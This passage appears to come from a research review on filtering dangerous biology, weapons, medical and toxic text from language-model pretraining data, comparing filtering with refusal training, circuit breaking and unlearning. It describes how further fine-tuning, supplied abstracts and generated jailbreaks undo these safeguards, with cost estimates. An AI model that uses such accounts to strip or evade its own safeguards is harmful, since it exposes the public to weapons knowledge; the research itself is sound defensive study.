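O'Brien and colleagues checked about 410 million web documents for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Running a language model over all of them would have taken a lot of compute, so they used a keyword search to clear most of the documents and a classifier to examine the rest.

The keywords came from the scientific papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A language model picked out about 6,000 terms that appear in these papers but rarely in ordinary text. Software then searched every document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went into the training data without further checks.

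A document with two or more of the terms might describe a dangerous technique, but it might also be a news story about a flu outbreak. To tell the two apart, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model suited to sorting text, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but websites might present the same facts as lectures or exams. So the researchers had a language model rewrite many of the papers in those forms and added the new versions to the training data.

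The classifier gives each document a probability of containing the target knowledge, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which documents are removed. A cut-off of 50% would have removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about one in nine of those with two or more listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they mostly used a cut-off of about 1%. Their "strong filter" removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. Most of those documents were probably harmless, judging by the classifier's results.

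Even when the classifier checked documents for every stage of training, filtering added only 0.83% to the total computation. About half of that went into generating examples to train the classifier. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 processors.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. They trained the filtered models on the same amount of text as the unfiltered one, with some documents repeated or replaced to make up for those removed. Any difference in knowledge should therefore come from the content of the text rather than its quantity.

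The "weak filter" in the table used only keywords for the web text, and both keywords and the classifier for the final 50 billion tokens. The two WMDP scores come from the stricter versions of the biology test described in the first section.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | 0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Final-stage documents removed | 0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
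| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |

When the models could not see the answer options, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing, which scores 25%. On the multiple-choice version, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. For the weak filter, the fraction is (34.0 − 25) / (43.0 − 25) = 0.50. Some of the remaining lead may reflect skill at choosing between options rather than knowledge of biology, since it almost disappears when the options are hidden. The strong filter removed more text than the weak one, but its model scored slightly higher on the multiple-choice version. The difference is about 12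 questions out of 868, so it could easily be chance.

General ability changed little, although the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the text did so little harm, and concluded that removing too little is probably a more common mistake than removing too much.

The unfiltered model was weak. The researchers stopped training it once it scored about 50% on the ordinary biology test, and spent the rest of their computing budget on the filtered versions. Filtering could remove more capability from a stronger model, which might also learn more from any dangerous documents the filter missed.

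For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, alone and with latent adversarial training. Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered scores more on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering lowered them more when the options were hidden.

### Further training

The difference between the methods appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on the papers in the WMDP forget set. These papers include the sources of many of the test questions, so they are close to ideal for raising the score. The training ran for up to 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens.

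All the models' scores rose, but the filtered models still finished noticeably below the unfiltered one. The model protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little training. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperformed earlier safeguards by more than a factor of ten.

Further training on Wikipedia articles, which did not target dangerous biology, also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out of the weights, whereas circuit breaking had only made it harder to reach.

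The study did not compare filtering with ordinary refusal training, so the factor of ten does not measure the difference between them. It used base models that had never learned to follow instructions, and the researchers chose circuit breaking as a comparison because earlier work had found it the most resistant to tampering. Refusals would probably have lasted no longer than circuit breaking, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

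Ten thousand steps is also little training in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that one such run costs about $50 in processor time and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. Since the run did not fully undo the filtering, doing so might cost somewhat more, but computing power would hardly be an obstacle.

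O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to obtain. Based on what WMDP cost to make, they suggest that collecting truly dangerous documents could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. This argument is reasonable for secret or scattered knowledge but weaker for published science, because the forget set came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget-set papers with mistakes, subtle in one version and blatant in the other, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. They suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. They also doubt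 that unconnected false statements gave the models any coherent wrong beliefs.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that has never read about a technique may still be able to use a description of it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers in the forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and easy with it.

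The filtered models did little better than guessing unless the prompt included the abstracts, in which case they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read a scientific paper and answer questions about it. An AI agent that can search the web could find such papers itself.

Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, because it disrupts their processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking also resisted several other attacks better than models with only one. But none of the models withstood further training combined with the abstracts. The further training presumably disabled the circuit breaking, and the abstracts then supplied the facts that the filter had removed.

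O'Brien and colleagues noted that if the dangerous information is easy to find, an attacker could read it without a model's help. But a model could still help an attacker who can't understand the information by explaining it.

A company that keeps its weights private could use the same property by training one filtered model and connecting it to a database of dual-use research only for users it trusts. A vaccine researcher would then get informed answers, while other users would get a model without that knowledge.

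### Anthropic's weapons filter

In August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reported filtering for a wider range of dangers in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on the same number of unfiltered documents.

The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary science questions to produce harmless documents, and a helpful-only version answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. They scored each classifier by F1, which is 1 for a classifier that flags every harmful document and nothing else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what to flag, scored 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored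 0.94.

Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the pretraining text, so the researchers used the small model, and in one version had Sonnet check its results. Sonnet had the best F1 score on the generated documents, but adding it made the filter worse: a model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues think real web pages may have differed too much from the generated documents. A high score on generated documents therefore doesn't guarantee that a filter will work, and developers may have to train models to find out.

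They chose the small model alone. With their preferred cut-off, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues reported this as a 33% reduction, based on how far each model was above guessing:

share of the lead that remains = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

So filtering removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. By the formula for blind guessing in the first section, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model about 8%.

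Dividing by a small lead also makes the result sensitive to measurement error. Each accuracy figure had a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. Calculating the reduction the same way for O'Brien and colleagues' filters on multiple-choice biology gives 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one, though they used different models and questions.

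The unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing, so it had learned little dangerous knowledge that a filter could have kept out. The experiment shows that filtering can reduce such knowledge selectively, but it shows little about how much a current leading model would lose.

Chen and colleagues' preferred cut-off caused no significant loss in ordinary prose, programming, mathematics or the academic subjects in MMLU. When they filtered more aggressively, performance on harmless chemistry and biology declined first. They did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

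### Filtering single tokens

Both of these filters keep or discard whole documents, but a document can contain a dangerous sentence among many harmless ones. Rathi and Radford therefore tried filtering individual tokens. One web page in their data describes a water-saving way to grow vegetables and briefly mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. A token filter can remove just the words about disease and keep the rest of the page.

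Weapons knowledge is hard to measure in small models, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. Separating those two subjects is roughly as hard as separating dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

Labelling every token by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a language model's internal states down into thousands of features, each responding to a particular kind of content. They identified 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them responded strongly to it. They then extended the labels to neighbouring tokens with weaker responses, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count as medical. Running this tool on the full dataset would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier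 to reproduce its labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since a word such as "virus" may refer to biology or computing.

The researchers tested two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. In "loss masking", the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. "Removal" also replaces the words with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. In models with 521 million weights, token filtering consistently reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

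Rathi and Radford measured the effect across model sizes by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At their largest size, 1.8 billion weights, the unfiltered model would need about 1/30 as much computation as a model trained with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 as much as one trained with token removal. They call these 30-fold and 7,000-fold "compute slowdowns".

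A 7,000-fold slowdown does not make the model 7,000 times worse at medicine. Prediction loss usually falls slowly as computation C increases, roughly as

L = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants. If filtering slows learning by a factor of s, the filtered model's loss is higher than the unfiltered model's by a factor of s^b. Suppose b is 0.05, an invented but plausible value. A 30-fold slowdown then raises the loss by 30^0.05 = 1.19, or 19%, and a 7,000-fold slowdown raises it by 7,000^0.05 = 1.56, or 56%.

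Direct tests of medical knowledge are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded the models' answers to common health questions from the public, and judged the token-filtered models correct far less often than the unfiltered model. One token-filtered model called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". Document filtering had a milder effect on these answers. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology but not on other subjects.

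Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method described in the previous section. They trained each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model, and counted the tokens this took. The table shows the token counts for the largest models as multiples of RMU's count.

| Safeguard | Further training needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
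| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

RMU initially made the model worse at medicine than any of the filters did, but most of that effect vanished almost as soon as further training began. Only token removal had the more than tenfold advantage over RMU. The effect of document filtering, which Anthropic and O'Brien and colleagues used, lasted only 1.5 times as long as RMU's. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger gap between document filtering and circuit breaking, but they used bigger models and a narrower subject, and measured performance with exam questions instead of prediction loss. A filter's durability probably depends as much on how thoroughly it removes a subject as on its being applied before pretraining.

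When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the cut-off to remove more text, though the model then loses some general ability. With enough computation, a large model can relearn much of the removed harmless material from the text that remains.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford cautioned that this trend might reverse in much larger models, because they could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Current leading models are far larger than any in these experiments.

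### Protein models

Developers already use filtering to justify releasing some biological models openly. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot's base model trains on text. Scientists use such models to predict how proteins behave and to design new ones, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus. To reduce this risk, developers left many viral sequences out of the training data for two open-weight biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

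Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and several research organisations, tested this safeguard on ESM-2, a family of protein models. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights from scratch. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

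In three tests, the models had to fill in hidden amino acids, predict how mutations would affect a protein, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch. On viral proteins, filtering made the larger models worse at all three. On other proteins, performance stayed about the same or slightly improved.

The effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. The researchers measured how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest models, agreement on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 when the researchers had removed all viral proteins from the training data. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

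The protection was uneven, however. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, on which the unfiltered models had performed best. In the largest model, filtering cut agreement on retrovirus mutations by 0.342, but agreement on mutations in the influenza family by only 0.018. An average over all viruses could therefore hide how little a filter protects against a particular virus that worries the developer.

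Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences, and every model regained its average performance on viral proteins. For the largest model, this training took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. It used less than 1% of the original training computation, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Recovering the ability to predict mutations cost less, roughly $16 to $23.

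The AI Security Institute's own summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Its measurements are compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues, though the two conclusions may sound opposed. The largest protein model needed roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to recover fully, well above the 305 million used in the earlier study, which stopped before its filtered models had caught up. The comparison is loose because a token of protein is not equivalent to a token of English. Both studies suggest that the computation for such fine-tuning costs tens or perhaps hundreds of dollars.

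The missing data is much easier to get for proteins than for weapons, because most protein sequences are in public databases. The cost estimates leave out the work of finding and preparing these sequences. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering may have to be combined with controls on access to the data or the models. They saw some promise in controlling data, because leaving out one family of viruses mostly affected performance on that family, and the model did not easily make up for the missing sequences by learning from other viruses.

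Permitted data could still restore some of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model with 3 billion weights on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its agreement with laboratory results on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. Some of the information needed for viral proteins evidently applies to proteins in general. The filtered text models, by contrast, did not improve on WMDP after training on Wikipedia, perhaps because a specific fact about a virus is harder to work out from unrelated text.

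*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that further training can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. Simple probes could sometimes extract potentially dangerous information from the models' internal states even when the models had no further training.

It is unclear whether larger models will need more retraining to regain the removed capabilities. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein study, larger models needed more data, even as a share of the original training data. Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed a smaller share. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one copy of each model, so chance may account for some of the differences between sizes. Their tests also measured general skill with viral proteins, which is only loosely related to the ability to cause harm.

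### Filtering and refusal training compared

Filtering and refusal training both start with people or software labelling harmful text, but they have different costs and fail in different ways.

| | Data filtering | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| What developers label | Documents or tokens that contain dangerous knowledge | Requests for harmful help, and often the answers |
| When they use the labels | Before pretraining | After pretraining |
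| Cost | Under 1% extra computation in one study, plus the work of building a classifier | A few hundred examples for basic refusals in a small model, and many more to resist attacks |
| Factor lowered | The chance that an answer is correct | The chance that the model complies |
| Dual-use losses | All users lose the knowledge, including researchers and defenders | Some legitimate users get refusals, but the knowledge remains |
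| Ease of revision | Requires new pretraining, or further training on the missing text | Requires another round of fine-tuning |
| Durability | Withstood harmless further training in text models, but training on the missing material can undo it | Harmless fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Dangerous information in the prompt | The model can still use it | The model can refuse to use it |

Filtering requires few extra resources only if the developer is about to pretrain a model anyway. A developer who later discovers that the filter removed too little must pretrain a new model or turn to unlearning to correct the mistake. Refusal training is much easier to revise when a new danger is discovered.

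Correcting a filter that removed too much is easier. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in pretraining, so they suggested that a developer could add dual-use material back with a reasonable amount of extra training. The developer could then offer the filtered model to the public and the model trained on the restored material to trusted users. With refusal training, a developer can serve both groups from one set of weights, as OpenAI does by adjusting how readily GPT-6 Astra refuses. However, those weights still contain the dangerous knowledge.

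Filtering works best when the harmful knowledge is specific and appears in a small share of documents. Rathi and Radford think it is hard to get right for dual-use knowledge, where the same fact may help both a doctor and an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does little against general tendencies, such as writing insults, which a model can learn without rare facts.

For an open-weight model, durability probably matters most, which favours filtering, because an attacker needs the right documents to restore the knowledge. For a model behind a company's own interface, refusals have an advantage because they can block requests that include the dangerous information. A developer can use both methods, since they lower different factors. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions more readily than unfiltered models did.

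Outsiders can't easily tell how much protection filtering gives today's leading models. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several companies, including OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss, had mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but that none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how this affected the model's abilities.

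## Whether a model must see harmful text to refuse it well

Removing harmful text before pretraining could make a model worse at refusing harmful requests. To refuse a request because it is harmful, the model must first recognise the harm, and An, Kim and Kim's experiments suggest that models learn to do this mostly during pretraining. A model that has never read a threat, a scam email or an account of a poisoning might have little basis for recognising harmful requests. Data filtering would then make refusal training less effective, and a developer who used both would get less protection than the two-factor formula suggests.

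Experimental results are mixed. Some exposure to toxic language has made models easier to correct afterwards. But one way of removing a specialist subject from the training text made refusals easier to teach.

### Toxicity filters

The worry grew out of research on toxicity, which covers profanity, insults, threats and sexually explicit text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different selections of text. For some models, they used an automated classifier to score every document's toxicity from 0 to 1 and removed those above a cut-off. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

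The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The inverse filter, which removed the least toxic text, produced the best results on every identification test. The smaller dataset probably doesn't explain why heavy filtering hurt identification, because removing low-quality text also shrank the dataset but improved identification.

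The loss in ability to identify toxic text may be small, however. In a related experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed all the books from one dataset, which made up about 7% of it and contained a lot of toxic language. The resulting model produced 6.2% less toxic output than the unfiltered one, and its scores for identifying toxicity fell by 1.3%. All these models could still identify most toxic text, but that is a classification task, and none of them had to refuse anything.

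Meta used a similar argument to justify light filtering in *Llama 2* (2023). It did not filter the pretraining data for toxicity, partly so that developers could use the model to detect hate speech and partly to avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the English documents it checked as more likely toxic than not.

Meta's other reason was that it had observed that models pretrained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. The chat version of Llama 2 did learn quickly. After it was trained on a few thousand written examples of safe answers, its own were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and Meta switched to reinforcement learning. But one model's quick progress isn't enough to establish that toxic text was the reason. Meta also warned that the base models needed substantial safety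 training before anyone released a product based on them.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the idea by adding toxic text to the pretraining data. (They are not the Li and colleagues who made WMDP.) They drew on the finding by Lee, Bai and colleagues that DPO bypasses a model's toxic components without removing them. They reasoned that if later training can't remove the concept of toxicity, it may help if the model represents it clearly.

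Their explanation of "clearly" is geometric. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal states, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues defined the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. Suppose that toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept. Pushing the internal state 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units along the harmless concept's direction, which may damage the model's writing. With an entanglement of 0.43, the side effect is only 4.3 units.

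The largest entanglement among N concepts in M dimensions is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). Li and colleagues trained tiny models that had to fit 12 concepts into 4 dimensions, for which this limit is 0.43. Entanglement in these models averaged about 0.8. A concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it lowered its entanglement towards the average.

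They then pretrained language models with about one billion weights on different mixtures of text. Every mixture contained the same clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and the share of added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse, ranged from 0% to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture.

Probes for toxicity were slightly more accurate on average in the models trained with 25% 4chan text than in those trained on clean text alone. More attention heads, the separate units within attention, also gave a very accurate signal. This matters for steering, which shifts a model's internal states away from toxicity while it generates text. Li and colleagues applied steering to 30 heads at three strengths.

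The table compares pretraining on clean text with pretraining on a mixture containing 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100 and are measured on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups. Prediction loss, measured on ordinary web text, rises when a treatment damages the model's general ability.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text | Loss, 10% 4chan |
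|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful writing | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it. After every treatment, it was the less toxic of the two, although supervised fine-tuning had little effect on either model.

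Strong steering exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage, because it damaged the clean model's general ability much less. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, since their losses were similar (2.85 and 2.88). The 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8), but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3). Under weak steering, where the losses were also close, the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets.

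Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to about 10%, then increased with larger shares, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues did not recommend 10% as a general rule and said developers would have to find the right amount by experiment.

Only one of their tests involved harmful requests. They applied automatically generated jailbreaks to 200 requests from AdvBench. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the two steered models is only 15 requests and could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about refusals, even though it is good evidence about toxicity.

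### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

A developer can keep much of the content of harmful text but change how it is presented, rather than deleting the text or leaving it as it is. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. Two classifiers scored web pages for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers used the higher score. They then treated the harmful pages in four ways.

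A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm and its context. For example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. Other pages became podcasts or classroom lectures. The rewritten collection contains about 100 billion tokens.

The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher", so that refusals would not appear only in chatbot transcripts.

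**Moral education.** A model turned these dialogues into articles about why the requested acts are wrong, written like ordinary educational web pages.

**Harmfulness tags.** Software inserted a special token as a warning tag at random places in harmful passages, covering 5% of their length, and never in safe ones, so the model learned to predict the tag in harmful contexts. A method called Safe Beam Search can use these predictions when the model writes an answer. It keeps several possible continuations at once, calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. If four continuations have tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.02 and 0.01, only the last two remain, and the method then favours the one to which the model assigns the higher probability.

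After pretraining, every model received the same kind of instruction training, including ordinary refusal examples. After this training, the standard model and the safety-pretrained one both complied with almost no harmful requests. Differences appeared after Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems, which can weaken refusals. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after the maths training, a measure the paper calls the attack success rate.

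| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after maths training |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

Only the first two rows compare a model that had read harmful text in its original form with one that had not. Removing that text raised compliance by five percentage points, which Maini and colleagues attributed to the model never having seen unsafe patterns. But the safe-only model also learned from a narrower range of text, which may explain part of the increase.

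More refusal training is a simpler explanation for the larger improvements lower in the table. Refusal dialogues and moral education are examples of the desired behaviour, so a model that reads them during pretraining gets far more of this training than one that sees refusals only at the end. The improvements are good evidence for starting refusal training early, but they don't show much about whether a model needs to see harmful text.

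When the researchers introduced the tags only during instruction training, compliance after the maths training was about 30%, almost four times as high as when the tags had been in the pretraining text. A tag rate of 5% worked better than 3% or 10%.

General ability was similar to that of a model trained on the original text. The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found none.

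### When to introduce the safety text

A model might benefit from learning ordinary language before learning about harmful subjects. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same kinds of text and the same size of model. Every model trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and other safety material from the beginning. Others trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the last trained on only safe text throughout.

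The best starting point depended on how the model produced its answers. The table shows which starting point gave the safest results with ordinary sampling, in which the model picks each token at random from the most likely ones, and with Safe Beam Search.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model completing harmful text | 20% or 60% | 0% |
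| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless maths training | 20% | 0% |
| Automatically generated jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Safe Beam Search usually worked best when the model had seen the tags from the start, which makes sense because the method depends on a strong link between the tag and harmful content. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more accurately in models with an earlier start, especially when the data included tags. But the jailbreak result does not fit this pattern, so a clearer internal distinction does not guarantee better behaviour in every test.

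Models with an earlier start were also trained on more safety material. With a start at 0%, it was included throughout all 600 billion tokens, while with a start at 60%, it was included only in the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledged that they had not held the amount constant. The extra material might explain why an earlier start sometimes worked better, but it can't explain why a later start sometimes did.

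With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of all the models. The others had been trained on refusal dialogues and it had not, so this is not strong evidence for exposure to harmful text. The experiment had no model trained on the original harmful text, so it can't show whether such training would have helped.

Starting earlier did not make the models refuse more harmless requests with ordinary sampling. With Safe Beam Search, it made them refuse slightly more, although the answers they gave were more helpful. Sam and colleagues used a broad definition of harm and said that specific dangers such as biological weapons would probably need more work.

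### Teaching filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford found that filtering pretraining data can make refusals easier to teach, at least when the filter removes a whole subject. They pretrained their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, using different filters for medical text, and then trained them to chat. Next, they fine-tuned each model to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer non-medical requests from Alpaca normally. They tested the models on new questions from both collections.

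| Pretraining text | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced by a blank marker | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens visible, but not used as prediction targets | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Few |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Almost as often as medical questions |

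Rathi and Radford suggest that the first model had an easier task than the others, because it only had to refuse questions containing words it had not been trained on. If recognising a medical question required knowing medicine, this model should have been the hardest to train.

A model can't use this shortcut to identify toxicity. An insult may consist entirely of ordinary words, which still appear in many harmless sentences after toxic text is filtered from the training data. The model therefore has to identify the insult from how the words combine. This would explain why filtering made models worse at identifying toxicity in Longpre and colleagues' experiments but helped with medical refusals here.

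The results from the other two filters are roughly consistent with this explanation. When the medical words stayed visible, the model could still learn something about them from context, so they were more familiar. Document filtering further reduced the difference in familiarity between medical and ordinary words, because it left stray medical words in other documents and removed many ordinary words along with the medical ones. This may be why the model had trouble telling which questions to refuse.

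They also used probes to test what the models could distinguish internally. The probes separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But they were noticeably worse at separating neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models, because both subjects are unfamiliar to a model trained on neither.

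A filtered model may be able to refuse a whole subject but not to make fine distinctions within it. Rathi and Radford consider this enough for refusal training, since the model only has to decline questions that it can't answer anyway. It might not be enough when a user supplies the missing information. If someone pastes in a virology paper, the model can use it, and would then need to distinguish a question about vaccination from one about making a virus more dangerous. Safe-completion training would also be difficult, because it requires a similarly fine judgement about how much detail is safe.

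The test was also easier than the ones developers usually face. Its ordinary requests were on topics far from medicine, so it did not show whether the models would start refusing harmless questions about biology. Rathi and Radford repeated the refusal training three times for each model, but a quirk in one model's pretraining could still have affected the results.

### Propensities and knowledge

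O'Brien and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile their success in filtering biology text with the evidence that exposure to harmful text helps. They suggested that training on harmful text may help developers control propensities that don't depend on precise facts, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests. Filtering should work better against scientific and technical knowledge, such as the details of a laboratory method, because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents.

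The hypothesis is that filtering makes the model's answers less likely to be correct but does not reliably make the model less likely to comply.

They tested the second part on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on the original text and one on text filtered for harmful content. Both were instruction-trained and had similar general ability. The researchers attacked the models in several ways, and GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 250 harmful requests for compliance, correctness and detail. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training on harmful examples, and it was considerably more vulnerable to one kind of prompt-based attack. Both models resisted some other attacks fairly well. Circuit breaking, unlike filtering, protected both models effectively.

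This supports the hypothesis, but the evidence is limited to two small models, as O'Brien and colleagues pointed out. Their own biology models show that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model, but not whether it makes refusals harder to teach, because these were base models with no refusal training.

The toxicity experiments are consistent with the hypothesis if it is about how easily developers can correct a model after pretraining, but not with the stronger claim that filtering has no effect on propensities. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models produced less toxic text, and so did Li and colleagues' models trained on clean data before any intervention. Exposure to toxic text became an advantage only after the researchers steered, prompted or fine-tuned the models.

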